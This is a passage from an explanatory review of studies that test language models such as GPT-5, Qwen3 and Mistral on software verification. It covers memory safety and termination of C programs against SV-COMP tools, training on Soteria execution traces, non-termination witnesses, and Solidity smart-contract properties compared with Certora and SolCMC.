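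The models confused "can" with "must" almost only when judging termination, where this error accounts for 49% of the missed violations. One program repeats a loop as long as an arbitrary yes-or-no value comes out as "no". Mistral Large 3 answered that the loop will terminate because the value can be "yes" at any point. That is correct about the value, but it shows only that the loop can end. The property requires every execution to end, and the execution in which the value is always "no" never does.

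Mistakes in reasoning caused 49% of the false alarms. In another 26%, the model was too cautious and objected to a safe operation, usually an addition that could not overflow or an access to shared memory that could not conflict. In 19%, the model misread the property, which in most of these cases was termination. In 5%, the model invented a fault outright.

### An odd number that never reaches zero

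In this program from the termination tasks, shortened here, `any_value()` stands for an input that may be any unsigned integer:

```c
unsigned int x = any_value();
while (x != 0)
    x = x - 2;
```

If `x` starts at 6, it goes through 4 and 2 to 0 and the loop ends. If it starts at 5, it goes to 3 and then to 1. Subtracting 2 from 1 would give −1, which an unsigned integer cannot represent, so C wraps the result round to the largest value of the type. For a 32-bit integer the sequence is

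```
5, 3, 1, 4294967295, 4294967293, ..., 7, 5, 3, ...
```

The loop ends only when `x` is 0, which is even. Subtracting 2 from an odd number always gives another odd number, including when 1 wraps around. "`x` is odd" is therefore an invariant for every odd starting value, and `x` never reaches 0. The loop cycles through all 2,147,483,648 odd values forever, so half of all possible inputs violate the property.

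Mistral Large 3 answered that the program always terminates. It identified the critical step, where `x` wraps round after 1, but then made two mistakes. It first gave the wrapped value as 4,294,967,294, which is one too low. That number is even, so the loop would count down to 0 from there. It later referred to the correct, odd maximum but claimed that subtracting 2 from an odd number repeatedly "will eventually reach 0", which a reader could refute by hand by starting from 5.

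The same program has no overflow under SV-COMP's definition, which covers only signed integers. Reporting the wraparound as an overflow would therefore be a false alarm, but a reviewer who ignored it would miss that the program can run forever.

### The forty-first byte

The second program needs no input at all. In condensed form, it fills a structure with zeros:

```c
struct compstat {
    unsigned int counters[8];   /* 8 x 4 = 32 bytes */
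    double ratio;               /*          8 bytes */
};

struct compstat cstats;
memset(&cstats, 0, 41);
```

The structure occupies 40 bytes, numbered 0 to 39. The call to `memset` zeroes 41 bytes, and the last, byte 40, lies outside the structure. The program has only one execution, and it breaks the rule that every access must stay within its object.

Devstral 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, calculated both sizes correctly. It then reasoned that the write would not crash the program because the extra byte lies on the stack, where a running function keeps its local variables. It called this "acceptable" and gave the verdict "holds".

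The prediction about the crash is probably right, but the property is violated whether or not the program crashes, as with the ninth write in `clear_first`. The compiler and later edits to the function can affect whether byte 40 belongs to another variable, and nothing in the model's input showed whether it does.

Such answers make up 27% of the missed violations, or 292 responses. Their explanations describe the fault, so someone who reads them has a chance to catch the error. A system that extracts only the final verdict discards that evidence. In the larger group, where the model's reasoning never covered the failing input, the explanation contains no hint of a problem.

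### Training a model on a verifier's records

Bayer and colleagues then tried to teach a small model to look for failing executions. They used records produced by Soteria, a library for building symbolic execution engines, which Ayoun, Sjöstedt and Raad (2025) present together with an engine for C. Soteria can log every step of an analysis as a web page, grouped by path. If the solver cannot decide whether a path is possible while Soteria is looking for bugs, Soteria drops the path to avoid reporting faults that cannot happen.

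The C engine can analyse functions without knowing what code will call them, so it needs a rule for which failures count as bugs. A function that reads through a pointer fails if a caller passes an invalid pointer, but perhaps no caller ever does. Soteria therefore reports only manifest errors, which *Outcome Logic* (2023) describes as errors that occur however the surrounding procedure is used. On one library of C data structures, Ayoun and colleagues found that Gillian-C, a comparable tool without this filter, produced over 4,000 summaries of possible bugs. Soteria reported one bug, and the library's maintainers accepted a repair.

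For the training data, Bayer and colleagues ran Soteria on ordinary open-source C code and kept 3,208 traces that end in a manifest bug. In one, a function declares a variable `x` and compares it with 10 without giving it a value. Soteria records `x` as uninitialised, moves on to the comparison, and reports an access to uninitialised memory with its line and column.

The model was Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. In continued pretraining, it learned to predict the text of the traces one token at a time, as it had earlier with general text. The training data contained no benchmark questions or example answers. Training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

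The team tested the model with and without extended reasoning, in which it writes out a long series of steps before answering. The table also includes the untrained Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Property holds | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 85.4 | 48.0 |
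| Qwen3-8B with traces | off | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with traces | on | 78.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 95.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 95.2 | 77.8 |

Training and reasoning together raised the share of violations the model found from 49.4% to 67.3%. Without reasoning, training mostly made the model more likely to answer "violated". Its accuracy rose 7 points on violated properties but fell 11 on properties that hold, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. The shift was larger for data races, where accuracy rose 8 points on violated properties and fell more than 25 on properties that hold.

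With reasoning switched on, the trained model also scored much lower on properties that hold than the original model had, at 78.0% compared with 90.7%. Most of that loss consists of missing answers. The model may write at most 8,192 tokens, the word fragments in which it produces text, and it often used them all up before stating a verdict. Separating these missing answers, which the scores count as wrong, from actual wrong verdicts gives a different picture:

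| Outcome | Original model, reasoning off | Trained model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | about 48% | 20% |
| Violated property, no verdict | about 3% | 13% |
| False alarm | about 9% | 8% |
| Holding property, no verdict | under 1% | 14% |

The rate of missed violations fell by more than half, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. A missing answer is also less dangerous than a wrong "holds", because the user knows the question is still open. Among the readable answers, the trained model correctly judged 90.8% of the properties that hold and 77.1% of those that can be violated. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, since the programs on which it ran out of space are likely to be harder. Tripling the limit added only 1.8 points to overall accuracy, and 10% to 14% of the tasks still ended without an answer.

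One program shows the kind of case the trained model learned to handle. It fills an array of 1,024 entries with arbitrary numbers and then searches for the first zero:

```c
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++) {
    if (i >= 1024) break;
}
```

The test against 1,024 comes too late to prevent an out-of-bounds read. If no entry is zero, `i` reaches 1,024, and the loop condition reads `A[1024]`, one place past the end of the array, before the test inside the loop can stop it. The original model called the program safe in all eight attempts. Its reasoning in one attempt was that the array is on the stack and its pointers are therefore valid. The trained model found the violation in all four attempts.

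### What in the traces helped

Bayer and colleagues varied the training data to find the source of the improvement. Without extended reasoning, the original model found 49.4% of the violations, and the model trained on bug traces found 56.7%. Training on C source files without traces lowered the figure to 40.2%, so more exposure to C code cannot explain the gain. Training on all 34,495 traces, including those with no violation and those whose bugs depend on the caller, gave 39.9%. Adding two example traces to the prompt instead of training gave 41.1%.

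Smaller sets of traces did better than larger ones, but the larger sets also had a lower proportion of manifest bugs. One set of 5,048 traces, for instance, included only 754. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a set's size from the effect of its proportion of manifest bugs.

The format of the traces mattered much more with reasoning than without it. Soteria's web pages mark each step with tags that show its place in the execution. When the team removed the tags and trained on plain text, the result without reasoning was only 3 points lower. With reasoning, it fell to 33.2%, and 45% of the responses contained no readable verdict. Summaries of the traces in ordinary English did even worse, with no readable verdict in 62% of responses. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the tags help the model keep its place in a long argument. The unreadable answers fit that explanation but do not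 confirm it.

After training, the model found more violations of all five properties, although Soteria has no specific checks for termination, data races or the benchmark's error function. The share of violations it found rose from 37.5% to 66.0% for overflows, from 19.0% to 47.0% for memory safety, and from 78.5% to 94.5% for termination. The improvements for data races and reachability were smaller and could be due to chance. The model still missed more than half of the memory-safety violations, even though Soteria mainly looks for memory errors.

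The exact size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The team compared 28 configurations on the same 500 tasks, with no separate set for choosing the best one, so the top score probably includes some luck. Training on the traces also teaches the model to report reads of uninitialised memory, as in the example with `x`, but the benchmark's memory-safety prompt says to ignore them. The trained model may therefore have misjudged some safe programs.

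### Reasoning without extra training

Extended reasoning on its own did not improve the 8B model's overall detection of violations. The model found somewhat more memory errors, overflows and endless loops, but its detection rate fell by 11 percentage points for reachability violations and 12.5 for data races. It also became less accurate on properties that hold. Missing answers explain part of these declines, because at least 9% of responses with reasoning gave no verdict in the configurations the team tested.

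Reasoning affected the 32B model quite differently. It raised the share of violations found from 56.9% to 77.8%, while accuracy on properties that hold stayed at about 95%. For memory safety, the share of violations found rose from 39% to 69%. This gain is larger than the one the 8B model got from traces and reasoning combined, and it required no training. Bayer and colleagues did not train the 32B model on traces, so it is not known whether the two improvements add up.

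The 14 models were compared without optional reasoning. Qwen3-32B missed more than 40% of violations in that comparison, but at most 22% on the same programs with reasoning turned on. A measured error rate therefore applies only to a model with the settings, prompt and output limit used in the test, and a team that deploys the model under other conditions would have to measure again.

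## Whether a program terminates: correct verdicts without valid evidence

The 14 models in Bayer and colleagues' study missed fewer violations of termination than of any other property. In a January 2026 paper, later revised, Sultan and colleagues tested five models on termination alone, using 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025. Four of the models could reason at length before answering. The best model, GPT-5, gave the right verdict on about 98% of the programs. When it answered "does not terminate", it also had to supply a witness that a separate tool could check. Only 41% of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a valid witness.

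For termination, a missed violation is a verdict of "terminates" on a program that can run forever on some input, and a false alarm is the opposite error.

### What Turing's theorem rules out

The theorem that no algorithm can decide termination for every program has a short proof. Suppose that a function `halts(p, x)` always gives the right answer about program `p` on input `x`. A programmer could then write this:

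```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p)
        loop forever
    else
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns "stops", and it stops if `halts` returns "loops". Either answer is wrong, so no such function can exist, and termination is undecidable.

The proof that termination is undecidable rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for all programs. It sets no limit on how well a tool or a model can do on a given collection of programs, especially if it may answer "unknown". Most loops that people write count through a range or walk along a list, so it is easy to name a quantity that shrinks on each pass.

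Earlier studies had found language models well behind classical solvers on planning and logical satisfiability, which algorithms can always decide in principle. Sultan and colleagues were therefore surprised to find models close to the best tools on termination, which is undecidable. They suggest that the benchmarks may explain part of this, since test problems for planning and satisfiability are largely synthetic, whereas SV-COMP's collection grew out of verification teams' practical experience and is closer to ordinary code. Classical tools had also left more room for improvement on termination.

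### Twenty answers for each program

SV-COMP labels 1,527 of the 2,328 programs as always terminating and 801 as able to run forever. The programs range from 45 to 96,827 tokens and average about 6,000, so the collection includes much longer programs than the benchmark of Bayer and colleagues does.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Meta's Code World Model (CWM) used extended reasoning. GPT-4o, which has no such mode, served as a baseline. Each model answered 20 times per program, or 46,560 times in total.

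The prompt contained one example of a program that terminates and one of a program that does not. It warned that a wrong "terminates" would bring the largest deduction and recommended answering "unknown" when in doubt, but it did not give the number of points at stake. These are SV-COMP's rules as the team applied them:

| Verdict | Program always terminates | Program can run forever |
|---|---|---|
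| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Does not terminate", valid witness | −16 | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", invalid witness | −16 | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A verdict is worth giving only if its expected score is above zero, which is what "unknown" earns for certain. Let *p* be the probability that the verdict is right, and *v* the probability that the witness is valid if the program really can run forever. Then:

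```
"terminates":          2p - 32(1 - p) > 0    if  p > 32/34 = 94.1%

"does not terminate":  vp - 16(1 - p) > 0    if  p > 16/(16 + v)
     every witness valid (v = 1):                p > 16/17     = 94.1%
     41.4% of witnesses valid (v = 0.414):       p > 16/16.414 = 97.5%
```

A model that gives a program a 90% chance of terminating should therefore answer "unknown", because answering "terminates" would lose 1.4 points on average. The second threshold rises when witnesses are unreliable, since a correct verdict earns nothing if its witness is invalid, but wrong verdicts are still penalized. If 41.4% of witnesses are valid, one false alarm cancels the expected gain from about 39 correct verdicts.

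### Scores with and without voting

The team scored each model in two ways. In the first, it picked one of the 20 answers at random. In the second, it picked ten, ignored any that were "unknown", and accepted the verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise, the result was "unknown". The team repeated both procedures 100 times and averaged the scores. The maximum score is 4,079, and the three tools' scores are their official SV-COMP 2025 results.

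| Model or tool | Score, one answer | Score, unanimous vote | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | | | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | | | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | | | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

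GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON, with voting, but both would have finished behind UAutomizer without it. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B gained the most from voting. It had answered "unknown" on only 2% of programs, although its answers for the same program often contradicted one another.

Voting works because wrong answers lose far more points than correct ones earn. Suppose that a program can run forever and that a model wrongly answers "terminates" in three attempts out of ten. A single answer loses more than nine points on average. Ten independent answers would all be wrong only about six times in a million, so the vote almost always ends in "unknown", which loses no points. Voting also discards correct verdicts. A model that is right in 95% of its attempts on some program would be unanimous only about 60% of the time. Voting also can't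 catch a mistake that the model makes in every attempt.

Voting raised Claude's competition score by 711 points but lowered its F1 for programs that can run forever from 0.96 to 0.89. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of these programs that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Sultan and colleagues counted "unknown" as an error when they calculated F1.

The ranking also depends on how SV-COMP weights its tasks. It divides them into four groups and gives each group a quarter of the total, whatever its size. The smallest, on arithmetic with individual bits, has 34 programs, and the largest has 1,820. Missing one violation therefore lowers the score by about 550 points in the smallest group and about 10 in the largest. GPT-5 led UAutomizer by 186 points, so their order would have reversed if GPT-5 had consistently misjudged a single bit-arithmetic program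 that can run forever.

A high score in this category is weak evidence that a model can demonstrate an infinite loop, because most of the available points come from programs that terminate. A terminating program is worth two points, and a program that can run forever is worth one. The maximum for all 2,328 programs is 4,079, which is 577 less than if each were worth two points, so 577 of them can run forever and the terminating programs account for the other 3,502 points. A tool that recognised every terminating program and answered "unknown" on the rest would score 3,502, more than Claude or UAutomizer and only 18 points less than GPT-5.

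### How often each error occurred

Sultan and colleagues do not list the numbers of missed violations and false alarms, but three of their percentages for single answers make an estimate possible. GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for

- 41.4% of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts;
- 40.7% of all programs that can run forever;
- 40.1% of all its "does not terminate" verdicts, right or wrong.

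Dividing the second figure by the first shows that GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 98.3% of the programs that can run forever. Dividing the third by the first shows that 96.9% of its "does not terminate" verdicts were right. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations, of 801 | about 14 (2%) | about 16 (2%) | about 180 to 220 (22–28%) |
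| False alarms, of 1,527 | about 25 (2%) | about 45 (3%) | about 55 (4%) |

A few "unknown" answers may be among the missed violations of the first two models. For Qwen3-32B, the range allows for them.

Bayer and colleagues found that most of their models tended to answer "holds", but the two strongest models here did not. GPT-5 missed violations and raised false alarms at about the same rate, while Claude raised false alarms slightly more often. Extended reasoning may partly explain this, as may the prompt, which described a wrong "terminates" as the worst mistake. Even with both, Qwen3-32B missed more than a fifth of the violations.

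GPT-5's "does not terminate" verdicts were right 96.9% of the time, just below the 97.5% needed to break even under the scoring. In unweighted terms, every 100 of these verdicts earned about 40 points and lost about 50, while Claude's earned about 39 and lost about 86. On single answers, both models would have scored more unweighted points by answering "unknown" instead. Their "terminates" verdicts made up for the loss. About 99% of GPT-5's "terminates" verdicts were right, well above the 94.1% needed to break even.

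The tools answered less often and made far fewer mistakes. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *15th Competition on Software Verification*, report the following results for the 2,146 termination tasks of the next edition:

| Tool | Score, of 3,734 | Solved | Right but unconfirmed | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
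| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

PROTON gave the right verdict on about 90% of the tasks and a wrong one on a single task. GPT-5 was right on about 98% of the 2025 tasks and wrong on nearly 40 of them. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the difference in wrong verdicts is large and matters to anyone who acts on a verdict without checking it.

PROTON's record rests only partly on proofs. It uses the bounded checker CBMC to look for a recurring loop state, which would prove that the program can run forever. Sultan and colleagues call this part sound. When PROTON finds no such state, it falls back on termination checks that they describe only as "high-confidence".

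### Witnesses that a checker rejects

In SV-COMP, a witness for non-termination is an automaton, a graph whose nodes represent program states and whose edges represent steps. The graph must contain a cycle that some execution can follow forever. The model does not have to name the input that starts this execution.

The team passed each graph to UAutomizer, which can both produce and check witnesses. UAutomizer follows the path in the graph, collects the conditions along it, and uses an SMT solver to determine whether an infinite execution could satisfy them all. This check usually takes less than a second.

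One of the paper's examples, shortened here, shows how a correct verdict can come with a bad witness:

```c
int i = any_value();
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5)
        i = i + 1;
}
```

If `i` starts at −4 or above, it reaches 0 or is already there, and the loop ends. If it starts at −5 or below, it gets stuck at −5, because the program skips the addition at that value. The program can therefore run forever.

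CWM reached this verdict, but the cycle in one of its witnesses includes `i = i + 1`, and no execution can follow that cycle forever. If `i` starts at −3, the additions bring it to 0 and the loop ends. If `i` starts at −10, they bring it to −5, where the execution skips the addition and leaves the cycle. In another of its ten attempts, CWM gave a cycle that returns to the top of the loop without the addition, and UAutomizer accepted it.

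These are the shares of correct "does not terminate" verdicts that came with a valid witness:

| Model | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.8% |

Formatting errors explain few of the failures. GPT-5's graphs had none, so all its rejected witnesses failed on content. CWM's formatting error rate was 25%. If GPT-5's witnesses had been equally reliable in all four groups of tasks, it would have lost about 330 points to invalid witnesses, twice the gap between its score and PROTON's.

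A rejected witness does not prove that the model had no good reason for its verdict, because it may have analysed the loop correctly but drawn the graph badly. The official competition also accepts a witness if any one of several checkers confirms it, whereas the team used only UAutomizer, so more checkers might have confirmed more of the graphs. Even specialised tools have some trouble producing witnesses that can be confirmed, and PROTON had 162 unconfirmed verdicts. For the user, though, a "does not terminate" verdict with a rejected witness is no better supported than one with no witness.

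Neither the models nor the tools gave checkable evidence for "terminates" verdicts, because the rules did not require any. A model earned two points for the verdict alone, and these verdicts produced most of its score.

### A condition on the inputs

Because the graph format is complicated, the team also asked models for a simpler kind of evidence called a divergence precondition. This is a logical condition that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For the loop above, the condition is `i <= -5`. The idea is related to the weakest precondition, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s to describe the inputs from which a program is certain to reach a desired result.

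Another of the paper's programs shows how exact such a condition has to be:

```c
int x = any_value();
int y = any_value();
while (y > 0) {
    if (x < 0)
        y = ~x;
    else
        y = y - 1;
}
```

The operator `~` flips every bit of a number, which turns `x` into `-x - 1`. If `x` is less than −1, each pass sets `y` to a positive number (2 when `x` is −3), so the loop never ends. If `x` is −1, the first pass sets `y` to 0 and the loop stops. If `x` is 0 or more, `y` counts down to 0. The program therefore runs forever exactly when `x < -1` and `y > 0`, which is the condition CWM gave.

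For the test, one annotator wrote conditions for 40 short programs with at most two unknown inputs. Four other annotators each checked some of the conditions and agreed with all those they checked. The SMT solver Z3 checked whether each model's condition was equivalent to the annotator's, so `x < 10` and `x <= 9` counted as the same answer. Each model made ten attempts per program in each format. The table shows the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of three does.

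| Model | Condition, one attempt | Condition, three attempts | Graph, one attempt | Graph, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 96% | 80% | 83% |
| CWM | 82% | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 94% | 77% | 83% |

Success rates on a single attempt were seven or eight points higher for conditions than for graphs. The difference between these programs and the full collection was much larger. Claude produced a valid graph in 80% of attempts here, but for only about 40% of the programs that can run forever in the main experiment. The format is therefore a smaller obstacle than the size and complexity of the programs.

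The 40 conditions are all simple. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that other programs would need more complicated ones, for example with squares or products of unknown inputs. These constraints are harder for an SMT solver, so the answer would be harder to check as well as to find.

The test was also stricter than a user may need. In one program, the loop runs while `i` is between −5 and 5, and each pass moves `i` one step towards 0, where it stays. Every starting value in that range leads to an infinite loop. CWM gave the condition `i == 0`, which the test counted as wrong because it covers only one of the eleven values. But the program does run forever when `i` starts at 0, so the answer contains a counterexample. That would be enough for someone deciding whether the program is safe to deploy, but someone deciding which inputs to block would need all eleven values.

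### Long programs and merged threads

All the models scored lower on longer programs. The programs behind each of GPT-5's outcomes had these average lengths:

| Outcome for GPT-5 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 4,422 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | 4,874 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 10,356 |
| False alarm | 6,607 |
| Missed violation | 13,492 |
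| "Unknown" | 6,658 |

The programs in which GPT-5 missed violations were, on average, about three times as long as those it correctly judged to terminate. That average covers only about 14 programs, so one or two very long ones could have raised it considerably. The programs in which Claude missed violations averaged 6,802 tokens. For both models, programs with invalid witnesses were more than twice as long as those with valid ones, and this comparison is based on more data.

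GPT-5's overall error rate of 2% is a poor guide to its error rate on any particular kind of program. About half of its errors were in a group of multi-threaded programs that makes up roughly 6% of the collection. It failed on 15% of these, or about 21 programs, mostly by raising false alarms, so this group may account for most of its roughly 25 false alarms. The largest group, at 26% of the collection, consists of variants of the same software with different features, and GPT-5 failed on only 1.3% of them. It made almost no mistakes on programs built around simple loops, arrays and recursion.

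The name of the multi-threaded group, *seq-mthreaded*, suggests that its programs are sequential versions, in which a single process carries out the steps of all the threads. Termination needs a more precise definition for programs with real threads. At a community meeting in April 2025 (minutes in SV-COMP, 2025), participants discussed whether a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever, counts as non-termination. They also discussed whether to consider only fair schedules, which eventually give every thread a turn. Without some fairness assumption, no program would count as terminating, because the scheduler might never run it. The participants asked one member to draft a definition.

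### Whether the models remembered the answers

Because SV-COMP's answers are public, the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, for several reasons. GPT-4o did much worse than the reasoning models, and scores fell as programs became harder. Many correct verdicts came with invalid witnesses, which suggests incomplete reasoning instead of recall. The models could also state conditions on the inputs, and answers in that format were not available online. On another termination benchmark, replacing the names in the programs with neutral ones did not lower the models' scores.

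Invalid witnesses are weak evidence against memorization. A model could remember a one-word verdict without remembering or understanding why it is right, and it would then produce the same pattern of correct verdicts and invalid witnesses. The decline with program length is also inconclusive, because longer programs are harder both to remember and to analyse. The conditions are better evidence because a model has to work them out from the code, but they cover only 40 short programs. The test with neutral names is the most direct, but it used a different benchmark.

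Participants at the April 2025 meeting proposed stronger tests. One was to negate an assertion's condition, which should reverse the expected verdict. Another was to insert a fault at a random place in a correct program and see whether the model's verdict changes. The person who suggested this expected language models to repeat the old verdict, which would now be wrong. An equivalent test for termination could be to delete the line that advances a loop counter. The models' scores on SV-COMP's published programs do not measure how they would do on such variants.

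### Language models as competition entrants

None of the five models has officially competed in SV-COMP. Sultan and colleagues finished their work after the 2026 deadline and suggested that language models might enter in 2027. PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE again took the first three places for termination in 2026. Beyer and Strejček's report on the 2026 competition has no column for language models in its list of verification techniques, although the list leaves out some rarer techniques.

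The rules make it difficult for AI-based tools to enter. At the April 2025 meeting, participants decided that developers must declare their training data and hand over all of it, along with the training scripts. The tools run outside the official ranking unless their developers persuade the jury to include them. Some participants objected that even unranked results would give a false impression of the tools' power, because a model might be fitted to the public tasks. Participants at a second meeting in May confirmed the decision.

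SV-COMP's *Submission* rules for 2026 also require a public archive that contains everything the tool needs. GPT-5 and Claude cannot be included because they are available only through their developers' services. An open model could be, but it would have to run within the competition's 15-gigabyte memory limit. Even compressed to four bits each, Qwen3-32B's 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes.

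The models earned most of their points with the verdict "terminates". A new witness format can express evidence for this verdict. Checking this evidence was optional in 2026, but SV-COMP has announced that it will be mandatory from 2027. If points then depend on the result of the check, as they already do for "does not terminate", a correct "terminates" verdict without evidence will earn no points.

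## Smart contracts: GPT-5 compared with two verification tools

The three leading termination tools in SV-COMP 2026 gave one wrong verdict between them. Verification tools for Solidity have a much worse record. In a study that Bartoletti and colleagues posted in September 2025 and later revised, the Certora Prover gave 114 wrong verdicts on 494 properties of smart contracts, while GPT-5 gave 42.

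Such errors are expensive because nobody can change the code of a deployed contract, and anyone can call its public functions. Bartoletti and colleagues put the losses from vulnerabilities and logic errors in smart contracts at more than $6 billion.

### Five contracts, altered by hand

The team chose five contracts and altered each by hand, adding logic errors or behaviour changes that could make a property true or false.

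| Contract | Purpose | Average lines | Versions | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Keeps users' deposits and pays them back | 28 | 17 | 27 |
| Vault | Pays its owner, who can cancel a pending withdrawal with a recovery key | 55 | 11 | 38 |
| PriceBet | Settles a two-player bet on the price of a token | 73 | 16 | 42 |
| PaymentSplitter | Divides incoming payments among shareholders | 145 | 10 | 17 |
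| LendingProtocol | Lends tokens, in a simplified version of the Aave protocol | 303 | 9 | 35 |

Pairing every version of a contract with every property of that contract gives 2,034 tasks. The team used 667 of them, and the property holds in 326 and fails in 341. The team sampled tasks for the three simpler contracts and meant to keep every task for the other two, but the final set includes only 122 of the 315 LendingProtocol tasks. If the doubtful tasks that the team dropped explain the gap, the hardest LendingProtocol tasks are missing, and the results on that contract overstate how well both the models and the tools perform.

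Bartoletti and colleagues had good reasons not to use the tools' output as the ground truth. In earlier tests, both Certora and SolCMC had reported properties as verified when they could be violated. Both tools simplify the rules of Solidity to keep the analysis manageable. Certora's language can express the properties in 74% of the tasks, and SolCMC's assertions can express those in 38%. Neither can express strategic properties, which hold when some sequence of transactions achieves a given result. An example is that no money stays locked in the contract forever. Scoring the tools against their own answers would also have guaranteed them full marks, as happened with CodeLogician.

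If an expert overlooks a quirk of Solidity and labels a violable property as "holds", a model that finds the violation will lose a point. The team wrote runnable attacks for the two complex contracts, which guard against the opposite mistake of labelling a true property as violable, but there is no comparable check for the "holds" labels.

GPT-5 and GPT-4, an older model without a reasoning component, received the code and a plain-English statement of the property. They had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", explain the answer briefly, and give a counterexample if the answer was "false". The prompt included an instruction to ignore the cost of gas, the unit the Ethereum blockchain uses to measure and charge for computation, because both tools ignore it.

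### Errors in both directions

| Contract | Properties that fail | Missed by GPT-5 | Missed by GPT-4 | Properties that hold | False alarms, GPT-5 | False alarms, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 68 | 3 | 21 | 53 | 3 | 14 |
| Vault | 56 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| PriceBet | 92 | 8 | 34 | 66 | 6 | 26 |
| PaymentSplitter | 85 | 15 | 41 | 75 | 7 | 30 |
| LendingProtocol | 40 | 3 | 11 | 82 | 3 | 30 |
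| All | 341 | 32 | 132 | 326 | 24 | 110 |

GPT-5 missed 9% of the violations and raised a false alarm on 7% of the properties that hold. GPT-4 missed 39% and raised a false alarm on 34%, and it did little better than chance on PaymentSplitter. GPT-4 answered "unknown" 11 times, and GPT-5 never did. Neither model favoured "holds" as heavily as most of the models that Bayer and colleagues tested on C.

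LendingProtocol is the longest contract, yet GPT-5 was right on 95% of its tasks. This surprised Bartoletti and colleagues, who offer several explanations. They had altered this contract cautiously to keep the ground truth reliable, so many properties have the same answer in most versions. More of its properties describe what a single function does, which is easier to check. Many also assume that the tokens follow the standard rules, which excludes attacks in which a malicious token runs its own code.

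### The same tasks for Certora and SolCMC

The team translated the properties into each tool's notation where possible. This gave 494 tasks for Certora and 254 for SolCMC, and GPT-5's verdicts on the same tasks can be compared directly with each tool's. Each percentage is a share of either the properties that fail or the properties that hold.

| Tasks | Tool or model | Missed violations | False alarms | "Unknown" or timeout |
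|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 expressible in Certora | Certora | 58 (24%) | 56 (22%) | 5 |
| | GPT-5 | 24 (10%) | 18 (7%) | 0 |
| 254 expressible in SolCMC | SolCMC | 14 (10%) | 25 (22%) | 48 |
| | GPT-5 | 19 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 0 |

GPT-5 made fewer than half as many errors of each kind as Certora. The comparison with SolCMC is mixed, because SolCMC missed fewer violations but gave no verdict on 29 of the 138 properties that fail. It missed 13% of the 109 it did judge, about the same rate as GPT-5. Of its 48 "unknown" verdicts, 41 came from PaymentSplitter, which has loops and multiplies unknown quantities together.

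Someone about to deploy a contract will want to know how often a verdict of "holds" is wrong. On the Certora tasks, 23% of Certora's "holds" verdicts were wrong, compared with 9% of GPT-5's. On the SolCMC tasks, 16% of SolCMC's were wrong, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. All four error rates would be lower for code in which fewer properties fail.

GPT-5 did about as well on the 173 tasks that Certora's language cannot express, with 9 missed violations and 5 false alarms. (Added to the errors on the other 494 tasks, these make 33 and 23, not 32 and 24, a discrepancy too small to affect any comparison.)

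The tools' scores also depend on who wrote the specifications. Bartoletti and colleagues already knew which properties were true when they added assumptions and invariants for Certora. An auditor without that knowledge could not do this, so Certora's rate of false alarms might be higher in practice. But an added assumption can exclude a real attack, or even every execution, so some of Certora's missed violations may be due to faulty specifications. Certora's own engineers might have written better ones.

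### A violation in an impossible state

Many of Certora's false alarms come from over-approximation. A contract's state consists of its stored values and the money it holds. Working out exactly which states can arise after deployment is often as hard as the verification itself, so Certora considers every state the specification allows, which may include states that can never arise. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) explains that whoever writes the specification is responsible for excluding those states.

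The original Bank contract is short enough to show the problem:

```solidity
contract Bank {
    mapping(address => uint) credits;

    function deposit() public payable {
        credits[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }

    function withdraw(uint amount) public {
        require(0 < amount && amount <= credits[msg.sender]);
        credits[msg.sender] -= amount;
        (bool success,) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
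        require(success);
    }
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the account that calls the function, and `msg.value` is the amount of ETH, Ethereum's currency, that the account sends with the call. If a `require` condition is false, the call fails and all its changes are undone. The line with `call` pays out the ETH.

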